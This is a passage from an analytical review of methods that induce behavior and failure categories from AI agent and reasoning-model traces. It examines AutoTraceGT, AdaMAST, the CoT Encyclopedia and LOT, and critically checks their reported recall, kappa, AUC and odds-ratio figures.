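For their comparison, Lu and colleagues used the expert list from *AgentDebug*, which sorts agent failures by the part of the agent they affect: memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. Experts had labeled 200 failed traces with a failure type and a written explanation of what went wrong. Of these, 100 came from the household tasks of ALFWorld, 50 from GAIA and 50 from WebShop, a simulated online store. Lu and colleagues ran AutoTraceGT, their automated version of grounded theory, on these traces with GPT-5-mini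 as the analyst model.

GPT-5 then compared category definitions two at a time and judged whether they described the same failure. One test in its instructions is whether a fix for one failure would also fix the other. A general pattern can match a typical instance of it, but a broad category covering many unrelated failures does not match any one of them.

The table shows AutoTraceGT's results, with the figures for a simpler, single-pass baseline in parentheses.

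| Benchmark | Expert categories | Induced categories | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Traces covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 15 | 20 (10) | 75.0 (60.0) | 60.0 (70.0) | 82.4 (60.8) |
| GAIA | 11 | 17 (12) | 73.7 (54.5) | 63.2 (41.7) | 58.0 (46.0) |
| WebShop | 10 | 13 (10) | 90.9 (63.6) | 88.9 (70.0) | 87.9 (78.8) |

Recall is about how much of the expert list the codebook recovers, and precision is about how much of the codebook has an expert counterpart. With $H$ for the expert categories and $C$ for the induced ones, the usual definitions would be

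$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\{h \in H : h \text{ matches some } c \in C\}|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\{c \in C : c \text{ matches some } h \in H\}|}{|C|}$$

The last column is the share of traces whose expert explanation fits at least one induced category.

AutoTraceGT's percentages do not fit these definitions. With 11 expert categories, recall on GAIA could be 72.7 percent (8 of 11) or 81.8 percent (9 of 11), but not the reported 73.7 percent, which is 14 of 19. WebShop's 90.9 percent is 10 of 11, but its expert list has 10 categories, and 75 percent of ALFWorld's 15 categories would be 11.25. The precision figures do not fit either. Elsewhere Lu and colleagues count 7, 8 and 2 unmatched categories on the three benchmarks, which would make precision 65.0, 52.9 and 84.6 percent. They give no formula that would explain the discrepancies, which may arise because the expert scheme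 pairs a part of the agent with a failure type, so there may be more pairs than types. Given these discrepancies, differences of less than about ten points mean little here, but it is still safe to conclude that AutoTraceGT recovered most of each expert list.

Recall also gives every expert category the same weight, so missing one common failure lowers it only slightly but leaves many traces unexplained. On GAIA, the codebook recovered about three quarters of the categories but covered only 58 percent of the individual explanations. The coverage figure is more useful to someone who wants to know why a particular run failed.

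The single-pass baseline used the same analyst model and the same judge. It read as many traces as fit into one context window and wrote its codebook in one go, and its recall was 15 to 27 points lower. Lu and colleagues take this as support for revising a codebook in rounds. However, the single pass also wrote shorter lists, and a longer list has more chances to match something. On ALFWorld, the baseline's ten categories were more likely to have an expert counterpart than AutoTraceGT's twenty. The experiment supports running the whole system over a single prompt, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from revision.

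All of these figures depend on GPT-5's judgment, so Lu and colleagues had two graduate students label 100 of the pairs, half matched by GPT-5 and half rejected, without seeing its decisions. The students agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74 and with GPT-5 at 0.66 and 0.76, so GPT-5 did about as well as a third person would have. On the 87 pairs where the students agreed with each other, they disagreed with seven of GPT-5's rejections and only one of its matches. GPT-5 was too strict, so AutoTraceGT probably recovered somewhat more of the expert lists than the table shows.

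Lu and colleagues also see theoretical agreement between AutoTraceGT and *AgentDebug*. *AgentDebug* argues that one early error spreads through an agent's later decisions. AutoTraceGT's core categories describe agents that have stopped taking in feedback, such as "ritualized non-diagnostic search" for WebShop. These accounts are compatible, but the first concerns where a failure begins and the second why the agent never recovers. All 200 traces were failures, so the comparison doesn't test whether either account explains why other runs succeeded.

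### The 17 categories without a match

Across the three benchmarks, 17 of AutoTraceGT's 50 categories had no counterpart on the expert lists. These 17 are the most direct evidence available that induction can find behavior experts have not listed. The same two students reviewed each category's definition, trace excerpts and the analyst model's memos, then labeled it a valid failure, a valid but neutral behavior, or spurious. Both judged all 17 valid. They agreed that 14 were failures and one was neutral, and disagreed on whether the other two were failures or neutral.

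This is a good result for a system that could easily have made things up, but the students judged whether the categories were valid, not whether they were new. The claim of novelty depends on GPT-5, because a category counts as unmatched only if GPT-5 rejects a match with every expert category. If GPT-5 is too strict, too many categories will be left unmatched. The students' unanimous approval would also have been more informative if they had been shown decoys, such as plausible categories written without reading the traces.

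Lu and colleagues give one example from each benchmark. The GAIA example is "signaled-but-unrealized shifts", in which an agent announces a new plan and then carries on as before. In the Harnby trace, this would happen if the model wrote "this table may be out of date, so I'll look for another source" and then sent the same query again. They argue that the expert scheme has no way to represent this failure, because it lies between planning and action and the scheme assigns each failure to one part of the agent.

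The argument works against that scheme, but others had already described the behavior. MAST's category for mismatches between reasoning and action covers it. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), a set of agent traces with expert labels, contains a similar case. An agent wrote that it would now call its search agent, but its code only printed the task description. The experts labeled this a tool selection error. The induced category is narrower than MAST's and arguably more apt than TRAIL's, since the agent had named the right tool. It also suggests a specific remedy, which is to check after every announced change of plan whether the next action differs from the last. The category is therefore a useful subtype of a known failure.

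The WebShop example, "mode oscillation without synthesis", is an agent that alternates between paging through results and restarting its search without learning anything from the pages. The experts had a label for this too, "inefficient plan", but they also used it for other kinds of wasted effort. Lu and colleagues make a fair point that such a catch-all label hides differences in what agents need. An agent that oscillates needs to remember what it has seen, while one that takes a long but steady route needs a better plan. The ALFWorld example similarly separates agents that take no action from agents that attempt an invalid or impossible one.

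*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) offers a scale for judging such cases. It compares MAST with a new list of failures for agents that work for different people and keep private information. A failure on the new list is "shared" if it occurs in both settings, "sharper" if it is a more acute form of a known one, "reframed" if its meaning changes, and "native" if it could not have arisen in MAST's setting. Applied loosely, this scale would class all three of AutoTraceGT's examples as sharper rather than native. Lu and colleagues presumably picked clear examples, so the other unmatched categories are unlikely to differ much more from known failures.

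### Agreement with expert labels on TRAIL

An induced codebook can also replace a hand-made one in a labeling task. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* with AdaMAST, a successor to MAST in which an analyst model writes the codebook for each new system. People set only three headings: failures of the whole system, failures of a particular role such as a checker, and failures specific to the subject matter.

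The analyst model first uses a sample of traces to describe the domain and its typical errors. It then identifies the agents' roles, while a simple program looks for signs such as loops, refusals and tool errors. Next, the model proposes codes under each heading in two passes, removes duplicates across headings, and checks names, placement and gaps in coverage. In 203 recorded runs, the median list length fell from 24 codes to 20 during the procedure, though 15 lists grew.

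The analyst model starts by suggesting likely failures for the system and subject headings, but not for role codes. It then looks for evidence in individual traces and keeps only the suggestions that the evidence supports. This protects against codes with no basis in the traces, but it steers the search toward failures the model could suggest in advance.

Before the list is used, four language models label held-out traces with it, five traces per round for up to five rounds. The list passes if their average pairwise kappa reaches 0.75 on the three broad headings and the codes cover enough of the failures. Otherwise, AdaMAST merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again. Cemri and colleagues say that passing shows only that models can apply the codes consistently, so they used TRAIL for evidence of correctness.

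Deshpande and colleagues built TRAIL from 148 traces, in which four annotators with experience in software engineering and log debugging marked 841 errors. TRAIL's 20 categories cover reasoning, planning and system execution. Cemri and colleagues induced 29 codes from the 117 traces of GAIA tasks without looking at the expert labels. A panel of four language models then labeled these traces twice with the same prompts, once with TRAIL's categories and once with the induced codes. Agreement with the experts was 0.516 for the hand-made categories and 0.682 for the induced codes. It rose to 0.725 when the panel had to cite evidence for each code and could discuss its labels.

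These figures are values of Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If chance alone would produce agreement half of the time, a kappa of 0.682 means agreement in 84 percent of cases, and 0.516 means 76 percent.

Surprisingly, the experts' own categories were worse than the induced codes at recovering the experts' labels. Overlap between the categories may explain this. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) criticizes TRAIL for having some categories that overlap so much that annotators must choose between them arbitrarily, such as "goal deviation" (the system strays from the task) and "instruction non-compliance" (it fails to perform the task). TRAIL files the first under planning and the second under reasoning, so an arbitrary choice between them also changes the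 broad area. The induced codes may have scored better because their definitions are clearer, which would be a real advantage but has little to do with discovery. The overlap also makes the expert labels a noisy standard for judging any list of categories.

The comparison is also coarser than the length of the two lists suggests, because Cemri and colleagues reduced every label to one of the three broad areas to make the lists comparable. At the level of TRAIL's 20 categories, agreement with the experts was only about 0.34. The 0.682 figure also depends on a lenient rule that counts an area if a single panel member marks it. The induced codes' score dropped to 0.500 when two members had to agree, and to 0.307 when three did. Cemri and colleagues report only one score for the hand-made list, so it is unclear whether it would still score lower than the induced codes under the stricter rules.

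A language model matched each induced code to its closest TRAIL category and found a clear counterpart for 28 of the 29 codes. Often, several codes matched the same category. Six matched "Incorrect problem identification", including one for confusing two entities and one for using the wrong date. By this count, AdaMAST's codes covered almost nothing that the experts had missed, whereas a third of AutoTraceGT's categories had no match.

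Much of this contrast probably comes from the matching rules. In the AdaMAST comparison, a narrow code can match any broad category that contains it. AutoTraceGT's judge rejects such a pair if the broad category also covers unrelated failures, as a category with six different codes under it presumably would. Under AdaMAST's rule, AutoTraceGT's "mode oscillation" would match "inefficient plan" and no longer count as new, while AdaMAST would have more than one new code under AutoTraceGT's rule.

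Cemri and colleagues make another argument against relying on a fixed list. They induced taxonomies for six domains and measured the overlap between each pair with the Jaccard index, the number of shared codes divided by the number of distinct codes across both lists. The average was 0.14. They argue that if one checklist were enough, induction would keep producing it. The overlap rose to 0.50 when they reduced the codes to general failures such as looping or breaking a format, so a fixed list does capture a common core. The 0.14 average would be more persuasive if reported with the overlap between two inductions from the same domain, because an unstable procedure would also produce lists with little in common.

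### Differences between models

The CoT Encyclopedia covers reasoning in general, successful or not. Lee and colleagues compared its six dimensions with the four predefined behaviors of Gandhi and colleagues. They asked which set does better at telling three reasoning models apart. Their measure was Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in units of the typical spread. For the shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of two models' responses that receive a label, their figures are close to

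$$d = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}}$$

On a set of competition mathematics problems, one label for Scope of Approach applied to 55.6 percent of responses from the model Distill-R1 and 33.2 percent of those from the model QwQ. This difference has a *d* of 0.46, close to what researchers conventionally call a medium effect. The largest *d* for any predefined behavior was 0.13, below the conventional threshold for a small effect.

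All of the larger differences involve Distill-R1. Between QwQ and the third model, s1.1, almost every difference on the induced dimensions is 0.09 or less, about the same as on the predefined behaviors. The one apparent exception, a *d* of 0.35 on Clarification Approach, seems to be a copying error, because it repeats the figures for Distill-R1 and QwQ. Lee and colleagues elsewhere report shares of 4.3 percent for QwQ and 2.8 percent for s1.1, which imply a *d* of about 0.08.

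So the six dimensions pick up something distinctive about Distill-R1 that the predefined behaviors miss. It could be a strategy or just a writing habit, such as listing all the options at the start, which GPT-4o classifies as "broad". The fact that a category separates models very well doesn't settle this, because a difference in style alone could separate them too.

The predefined behaviors may also have performed poorly partly because of how GPT-4o applied them. It labeled only 25 to 30 percent of responses as containing verification, but 68 to 74 percent as containing backward chaining. It is surprising that verification was less common, since these models reason at length and routinely check their work. If GPT-4o misapplied the four definitions in the same way for every model, the measured differences between models would be smaller than the real ones.

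### What readers find reasonable

Lee and colleagues also divided 100 responses equally among four human annotators, who answered four yes-or-no questions about each: whether the detailed criteria were plausible, whether the six dimensions summarized them sensibly, whether the analysis using predefined behaviors was reasonable, and whether the analysis using the six dimensions was reasonable. The annotators approved of the analysis using predefined behaviors in 51 percent of cases and of the stages of the CoT Encyclopedia in 92 to 97 percent.

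A gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 100 responses. But each response went to only one annotator, so agreement between annotators can't be measured. The format also favors the induced dimensions, because each offers two opposite patterns and most responses lean at least slightly toward one of them, so some description nearly always fits. A predefined behavior is either present or absent, which makes a wrong label easier to notice.

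The annotators were also judging GPT-4o's written analysis, not just the categories. In one example, a response works out the speed of light in moving glass and then confirms the formula by a second method. GPT-4o called this backtracking, mainly because the response kept verifying its calculations, but that is verification under Gandhi and colleagues' definitions. An annotator would have been right to reject this analysis, but the error was in how GPT-4o applied the category.

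In another example, GPT-4o analyzed a chemistry response both ways. With the CoT Encyclopedia, it found "highly iterative clarification" and cited remarks beginning "Wait, but". With the predefined list, it found backtracking, because the response kept returning to earlier conclusions. Both descriptions are plausible, but they refer to much the same passages, so the new label is a different and possibly vaguer name for the same behavior.

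The question printed with this example is about a synthesis that starts from limonene, but the response identifies an unknown compound from its spectra, so someone evidently paired it with the wrong question. The mismatch doesn't make either analysis less convincing, because GPT-4o's prompt contained only the rubric and the response. GPT-4o could therefore describe how the response reads, but could not judge whether the steps made sense for the problem.

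Better ratings would not remove this difficulty, because annotators see the same text as the analyst model and can only judge whether a label fits it. Any sensible reader would accept "corrects its own method" for step 4 of the Harnby trace. But if the model would have run the same calculation in step 5 without writing step 4, then the correction played no part in producing the answer, even though the label fits the text.

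## What induced categories can predict

Prediction is a stricter test of a category than plausibility. Researchers induce categories from one set of traces, use them to label a different set, and check whether the labels help predict a fact they can verify, such as which model wrote a trace or whether the run succeeded. For example, if two models correct themselves equally often, and runs with corrections succeed as often as runs without them, the category "corrects its own method" from the Harnby trace would predict neither the model nor the outcome, even if it fits the text well.

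### Guessing which model wrote a trace

Chen and colleagues built their method around this test. They call it the LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy (LOT). It compares two studied models that have answered the same questions, and each model gets a neutral codename, such as "Omelet" for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Real names often reveal a model's size or specialty, and the analyst model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, might then report what it expects of such a model. LOT runs as a loop:

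1. The analyst model reads one trace from each studied model on the same question, with the codenames attached. It lists features that distinguish the two, each with a name, a definition and an example.
2. It annotates 40 more pairs of traces with these features.
3. A logistic classifier learns to predict the author from the annotations.
4. LOT tries the classifier on new pairs from the training set. When a guess is wrong, the analyst model sees the codenames for that pair and proposes additional features, and the loop returns to step 2.

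The loop stops when the list of features stays the same for 20 iterations in a row, or when LOT has used twice as many samples as the training set contains. Chen and colleagues then measure accuracy on questions they kept out of the loop, usually a fifth of the total.

The annotations take one of two forms. The presence version records only whether a feature occurs in a trace. For the frequency version, the analyst model goes through the trace sentence by sentence and counts each feature. If $x_j$ is the value for feature $j$, the classifier estimates

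$$P(\text{author is A} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j)}}$$

With a single feature, "checks the answer format", and invented weights of $\beta_0 = -1$ and $\beta_1 = 0.8$, a trace's chance of coming from model A would be 27 percent with no format checks and 80 percent with three. Other classifiers would also work, but Chen and colleagues chose this one because its weights are easy to interpret, as they explain on their project page, *Their thoughts tell who they are*.

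The LOT study used 24,444 traces from 12 open models on five benchmarks in science, mathematics and code. LOT identified which of two models had produced a trace with 80 to 100 percent accuracy when the models differed substantially in size, base model or specialty, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was 80 to 93 percent for Qwen3-32B and the smallest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-0.6B, and fell as the models got closer in size.

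Models with a common base were also harder to tell apart. AceReason-Nemotron-14B is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with further reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the frequency version of LOT distinguished the two with only 65 percent accuracy, compared with 92 percent for AceReason and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Accuracy for the two related models was higher on a test of code understanding, at 95 percent.

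### How much the new categories add

Chen and colleagues also trained the classifier on Gandhi and colleagues' four predefined behaviors (verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining), which the same analyst model annotated. When distinguishing Qwen3 models of different sizes, the classifier was 11.7 points more accurate on average with LOT's features. The exception was MATH-500, where the predefined behaviors worked about as well for distinguishing the 4B, 8B and 14B models from the 32B model. This makes sense if those four behaviors cover most of the variation in how the models reason about competition mathematics.

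The results for AceReason allow a closer look at where the advantage comes from. Chen and colleagues compared it with five other models on five benchmarks, which gives 25 accuracies for each method. The averages are as follows:

| Categories | Presence only | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Four predefined behaviors | 60% | 77% |
| Features induced by LOT | 72% | 85% |

The induced features score higher in both columns, but counting the four old behaviors works better than noting the presence of the new ones. Much of the difference between these models is therefore in how often they do familiar things. On the harder benchmarks, the presence version often did little better than chance, while the frequency version did well. Chen and colleagues suggest from this that the models share a set of strategies and use them in different proportions.

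Category counts may also reflect the length of a trace. If one model writes twice as much as another, it will tend to have higher counts in every category, and a classifier could identify it even if the category definitions were uninformative. A length-only baseline would show how much this matters.

The comparison with the fixed list also favors LOT by design, because LOT adds features when the classifier fails to separate two models, whereas Gandhi and colleagues chose their list for another purpose. LOT is also not entirely independent of that list, since its prompts give the same four behaviors as examples, though with an instruction not to stop at them. Still, the results show that an analyst model can describe differences between models that also distinguish them on new questions. When Chen and colleagues instead gave the same analyst model sample traces from both models and asked it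 to guess which had written a new trace, accuracy was 23.8 points lower on average in the comparisons of model size.

A taxonomy can reach high accuracy and still be incomplete. If two models differ consistently in five ways, any one of them may be enough to separate the models, and the loop will stop without finding the others. LOT is therefore better at confirming that two models differ than at listing all their differences.

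### Features that identify a model without helping it

A feature can very reliably identify which model wrote a trace and still be unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B both answered about 98 percent of the questions correctly on one code benchmark, but LOT found that Qwen3-14B spent more steps simulating the code on example inputs, while QwQ-32B spent more on analyzing the input parameters. On another code benchmark, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and AceReason each scored about 84 percent, but Phi-4-reasoning-plus repeatedly checked that its answer was in the required format. This habit has little to do with working out what the code does, but Chen and colleagues point out that it is useful during training, because a reward program has to extract the answer from the text.

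Some identifying features look like strategies for solving a problem, not just ways of phrasing the solution. Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, whose developers trained its reasoning only on code, wrote a Python function and simulated running it in 20 percent of the MATH-500 problems. Qwen3-8B used code in 2 percent, and only to read diagrams already written as code in the question.

The habit of "visualizing" molecules in text, which LOT found in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues describe this as an advanced behavior, and it is more common in the larger model. To find out whether it goes with correct answers, they calculated an odds ratio for each feature $c$:

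$$\text{OR}_c = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid c) \,/\, P(\text{wrong} \mid c)}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no } c) \,/\, P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{no } c)}$$

For visualizing molecules, the ratio was 0.43 in Qwen3-32B. So if the model were right 60 percent of the time when it didn't visualize molecules, it would be right only 39 percent of the time when it did. Most other features typical of the larger model had ratios above 1 in the smaller ones. For example, "Verifying solutions against given options" had a ratio of 2.78 in Qwen3-1.7B.

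Chen and colleagues suggest that drawings are unreliable because plain text represents rings and other complex structures poorly. But a model presumably draws molecules only when the question is about chemistry, and perhaps only when the structure is complicated. In Qwen3-8B, "applying chemical knowledge" also had a ratio below 1, at 0.75. Chen and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent use of chemical principles, which often occurred in the same traces. Both results would also follow if the chemistry questions were harder than the rest, and the drawings could then even be helping.

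*VibeCheck* (2024), an earlier method for discovering differences in how models write, scored each trait separately on how well it identified the model and how well it predicted which response users preferred. The second score measures preference rather than correctness, but scoring the two kinds of prediction separately is useful for traces too. A habit of wording that identifies a model is less likely to predict success, because changing "Wait" to "Hold on" shouldn't change the answer.

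For agents, too, there is much stronger evidence that behavior categories distinguish one agent from another than that they predict success. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) compares behavior profiles, the proportions of different actions in a set of runs, on a scale where identical profiles have a distance of zero. Two samples from the same agent were typically 0.06 to 0.07 apart, and samples from different agents were 0.15 to 0.24 apart, so the profiles identify agents well. The evidence on success is weaker. In a sample of 32 software-engineering runs, the agent recognized that it lacked some knowledge and submitted its work anyway in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. A difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about a third of the time.

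Some categories describe agents' behavior accurately but don't predict whether a run succeeds. In *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), agents whose tool call had failed tried the same tool again in about 47 percent of cases, in both successful and failed runs. A reader might well take "retries a failed tool" for a cause of failure.

### When difficulty does the predicting

A feature that predicts success isn't necessarily a useful strategy either, because hard tasks can produce both the feature and the failure. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, writes "Wait" mostly on the hard ones, and gains nothing from it:

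| | Traces with "Wait" | Traces without |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 18 of 20 correct | 72 of 80 correct |
| Hard questions | 24 of 80 correct | 6 of 20 correct |
| All questions | 42 of 100 correct | 78 of 100 correct |

Over all the questions, the word "Wait" strongly predicts failure, with an odds ratio of about 0.2, but it makes no difference among the easy questions alone or the hard questions alone.

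Difficulty can also help to identify which model wrote a trace, even when both models answer the same questions, as in LOT, because the same question is harder for a small model than for a large one. On science questions, LOT found that small Qwen3 models often went in circles and switched between hypotheses. These may be habits of small models, but any model might do the same on a question beyond its ability. Comparing only traces in which both models reached the right answer would help to separate these explanations.

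Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 9,374 runs in which 19 coding agents attempted the same 500 tasks. A program assigned predefined categories by fixed rules, which separated, for example, a clean edit from one that caused a syntax error. When the researchers compared each agent's successful and failed runs across tasks, they faced the problem in the table, because agents fail more on hard tasks. When they compared runs on the same task, the usual link between long runs and failure reversed. Success was more consistently associated with gathering context before editing and with checking the result.

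Comparing runs on the same task introduces a different problem, because the runs come from different agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that how much an agent gathers context and checks its work depends on the agent and hardly changes with the task. The agents that check more may also have stronger language models, in which case checking would predict success partly because it indicates a stronger model. The cleanest comparison keeps both the task and the model the same.

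### Forecasting failure from half a run

Lu and colleagues tested whether AutoTraceGT's codebooks can predict failure. They used about 2,000 runs each from Tau-Bench (customer-service requests), Go-Browse (website navigation) and SWE-agent. They induced the codebooks from training runs only and hid the outcomes from the analyst model. The model then read the first half of each run and marked which categories were present and which related categories occurred together. An automated machine-learning program, which tries many kinds of classifier, used these marks to predict whether the run would fail.

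Plain accuracy would be misleading here, since 1,833 of the 2,000 SWE-agent runs failed and a program that always predicted failure would be right 92 percent of the time. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{score}_{\text{failed}} > \text{score}_{\text{successful}})$$

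A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results with GPT-5-mini as the analyst model were:

| Basis of the forecast | Tau-Bench | Go-Browse | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst model guesses directly from a few examples | 0.531 | 0.635 | 0.702 |
| Codebook from a single prompt with examples | 0.663 | 0.749 | 0.724 |
| AutoTraceGT codebook | 0.624 | 0.751 | 0.770 |
| Both codebooks together | 0.699 | 0.788 | 0.772 |
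| Plain clustering of the half-runs into ten groups | 0.687 | 0.620 | 0.767 |

All of the codebooks carry some information about the outcome, and using one predicts it better than having the analyst model guess. But the extra work in AutoTraceGT does not help consistently. On Tau-Bench, its codebook did worse than both the single-prompt codebook and plain clustering. It also did worse there than the single-prompt codebook with each of the other three analyst models. On SWE-agent, it was barely ahead of ten unnamed clusters. It was clearly better than clustering only on Go-Browse.

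Across the 12 combinations of four analyst models and three benchmarks, the AutoTraceGT codebook alone beat both the direct guess and the single-prompt codebook in 5, and the two codebooks together did so in 10. Lu and colleagues conclude that the codebooks complement each other, with AutoTraceGT providing broader patterns and the single prompt more concrete ones. That is plausible, but the improvement may also come from giving the classifier more features.

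Plain clustering may have done well on Tau-Bench because its clusters track task difficulty. Dar's experiments with Taxi showed that embeddings of agent steps mostly reflect their subject, so half-runs may be clustered by the customer's request. If some requests are harder than others, the clusters will predict failure without capturing any behavior. Lu and colleagues also split the data by run rather than by task, so attempts at the same task could appear in both the training and test sets. The AutoTraceGT codebook could benefit in the same way, because some of its categories may occur mainly on certain tasks.

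Taking the first half of every run may add another clue, because the number of categories in that half partly reflects the run's total length. Half of a long run contains more steps than half of a short one, so more categories are likely to appear in it. Someone watching a live run would not know when it had reached the halfway point.

Lu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model relating categories to outcomes. On Go-Browse, clicking a visible element on the page was associated with success (coefficient for failure −2.59), while clicking and then declaring the task complete without checking was associated with failure (coefficient 3.28). If the model is logistic, as is usual for outcomes with two values, the second coefficient corresponds to multiplying the odds of failure by about 27. These categories are more useful than a count of clicks because they capture what the agent does after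 clicking.

However, the coefficients should be treated with caution. On Tau-Bench, a fit with 36 degrees of freedom and only 170 runs scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well it explained the outcomes. A second fit with 792 runs scored 0.11. Overfitting probably explains much of the first score, since a model with many variables can fit chance patterns in a small sample.

### Many runs at the same task

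A researcher can remove differences in difficulty by collecting many traces on a single question. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 traces from a model on one logic puzzle and clusters their short steps by meaning. Any unfinished trace can then be represented as a sequence of clusters. To forecast how often the model will reach the correct answer from that point, the researcher finds the 20 stored traces with the most similar sequences and calculates their share of correct answers, weighted by similarity. The researcher then has the model complete the unfinished trace 150 times and compares the forecast with the share of completions that are correct.

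On six handwritten puzzles, this method had a lower average error than similar forecasts from embeddings without clusters. It did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro when Gemini could read 20 of the stored traces. None of the forecasts were very accurate. Predicting 50 percent every time beat both the forecasts without clusters and Gemini without stored traces. The clusters contain some information about where a trace is heading, but they do not predict it reliably. They also consist of steps specific to a puzzle, such as noting that a certain number is even, so they could not serve as general categories of behavior.

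The results are much stronger for agents that use tools. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, had three models attempt each task 50 times and kept only tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They embedded every action and every observation (the reply from a tool or a simulated user) and clustered the action-observation pairs separately for each task. Their clustering algorithm finds dense groups without needing a preset number of them, and puts isolated steps into a leftover group. They trained a simple classifier on about 33 of the runs to predict success from the sequence of clusters, then used it to predict the outcomes of the remaining runs.

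The task and the model are the same within each comparison, so neither can explain the predictions. The best classifiers based on clusters reached an AUC of 0.87 to 0.92 on Tau2-Bench, a later customer-service benchmark, and 0.86 to 0.95 on BFCLv3, which tests calls to software functions. On AgentClinic, where a model plays a doctor, they reached only 0.69 to 0.79. The order in which a run visited the clusters rarely improved predictions much. The clusters did not always help either, since averaging the embeddings of all the steps gave better predictions in five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

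This is the best evidence so far that groups induced from traces can capture something that matters for success, but it is not yet evidence about strategies. No analyst model named or defined the clusters. The observations, which are not the model's behavior, also predicted the outcome about as well as the actions did. For example, a cluster of replies that confirm a refund would predict success on a refund task because those replies nearly state the result. Gill and colleagues therefore also trained a neural network to make predictions during a run, or to wait when its confidence was low. At a strict confidence threshold, it made an early prediction for 45 percent of Tau2-Bench runs and was right in 84 percent of them. For BFCLv3, the figures were 37 and 90 percent.

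AgentClinic shows that even a perfect description of a trace's earlier steps may not be enough to predict whether the final diagnosis is correct. Gill and colleagues took runs that had ended in a diagnosis and had the model redo its final turn ten times with the same medical history. For the three main models, only 40 to 61 percent of runs were graded the same way every time. In the others, the same interview and test results led to both correct and incorrect diagnoses, so no category based on the earlier steps could fully predict the grade.

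The network's training carried over fairly well to other models but not to other kinds of task. On a benchmark absent from its training data, it did no better than the same network with random weights, and usually did worse. The signs of success apparently differ between a customer-service run and a medical interview, which is reason to doubt that one short list of behaviors could predict success on every kind of task.

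Gill and colleagues left the models' written reasoning out of all these predictions. They tested this choice on Tau2-Bench with Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, the only one of the three models whose reasoning is available. Without clusters, reasoning text alone gave an AUC of 0.886, close to the 0.910 for actions and observations, and combining them brought no improvement. With clusters, the AUC for reasoning fell to 0.790, while that for actions and observations was 0.916. This is only one model on one benchmark, but the drop suggests that clusters of reasoning text group many segments by features unrelated to success, probably including wording.

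## Tests that separate wording from strategy

Embeddings and analyst models both respond to how a sentence is phrased as well as to what it does. A category called "self-correction" may therefore contain little more than sentences that begin with "Wait". This would not be clear from the name, because an analyst model that reads fifty such sentences will reasonably call them self-correction.

Here are four sentences that could appear in the Harnby trace after the model has arrived at 22 percent:

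| | Changes the calculation | Leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with "Wait" | "Wait, that divides by the 2020 figure. I should use 1990." | "Wait, let me check that again. Yes, about 22 percent." |
| Has no marker | "Growth is relative to the starting year, so the divisor is 12,400." | "The town gained 3,410 people." |

A category based on wording would contain the sentences with that wording (the top row), and one based on strategy would contain the sentences that use that strategy (the left column). If most sentences have both or neither, the two categories are nearly the same, and LOT could use either to identify the author of a trace. Good predictions then can't show which category the analyst model has found. A useful test requires sentences with only the wording or only the strategy, so researchers have to look for both kinds or produce them.

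Subject matter can also be mistaken for strategy, as it was in some of Dar's categories. *Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) clusters sentence embeddings to find "modes" of reasoning, but one of these modes, "calculating total costs", mostly describes what the problems were about.

### When "wait" is a good sign of doubt

The best reply to this worry is that wording can be a reliable sign of function. People write "wait" when they notice a problem, and models learned the word from people. If the marker nearly always comes with a correction, a category built on it will find corrections, and it will do so cheaply. What matters is how much more often the marker follows a wrong step than a right one:

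$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(\text{marker} \mid \text{the previous step is wrong})}{P(\text{marker} \mid \text{the previous step is right})}$$

*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracks the word "wait" through the training of several models and uses injected errors to measure whether it signals doubt. When OLMo-3, an open model, was trained with reinforcement learning without first being fine-tuned on examples, "wait" became more common after both errors and correct steps. The increase was proportionally larger after errors, so the word became a better sign of an error.

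Even if training makes "wait" a better sign of an error, most uses of the word may still follow correct steps. Suppose one step in ten is wrong, and training raises the frequency of "wait" from 6 to 40 percent after wrong steps and from 2 to 8 percent after correct ones. Its frequency after wrong steps rises from three to five times its frequency after correct ones, but 64 percent of its uses still follow correct steps. A category made of "wait" sentences would therefore be mostly false alarms.

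These changes also make it risky to compare counts from different stages of training. In all but one of the model lineages in *Inherited, Not Invented*, "wait" had an earlier source, such as fine-tuning on other models' traces, so its rise during reinforcement learning does not show that the model had just learned to reflect. Replacing the word count with a judge model does not fully solve the problem. One judge agreed moderately with people on individual items but reversed the trend they had found.

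*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compares the markers a model uses before and after it settles on its answer. On three benchmarks, "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers both before and after that point. These words are therefore poor signs that the answer may still change. They could still be good signs of checking, since a check can confirm an answer the model already has.

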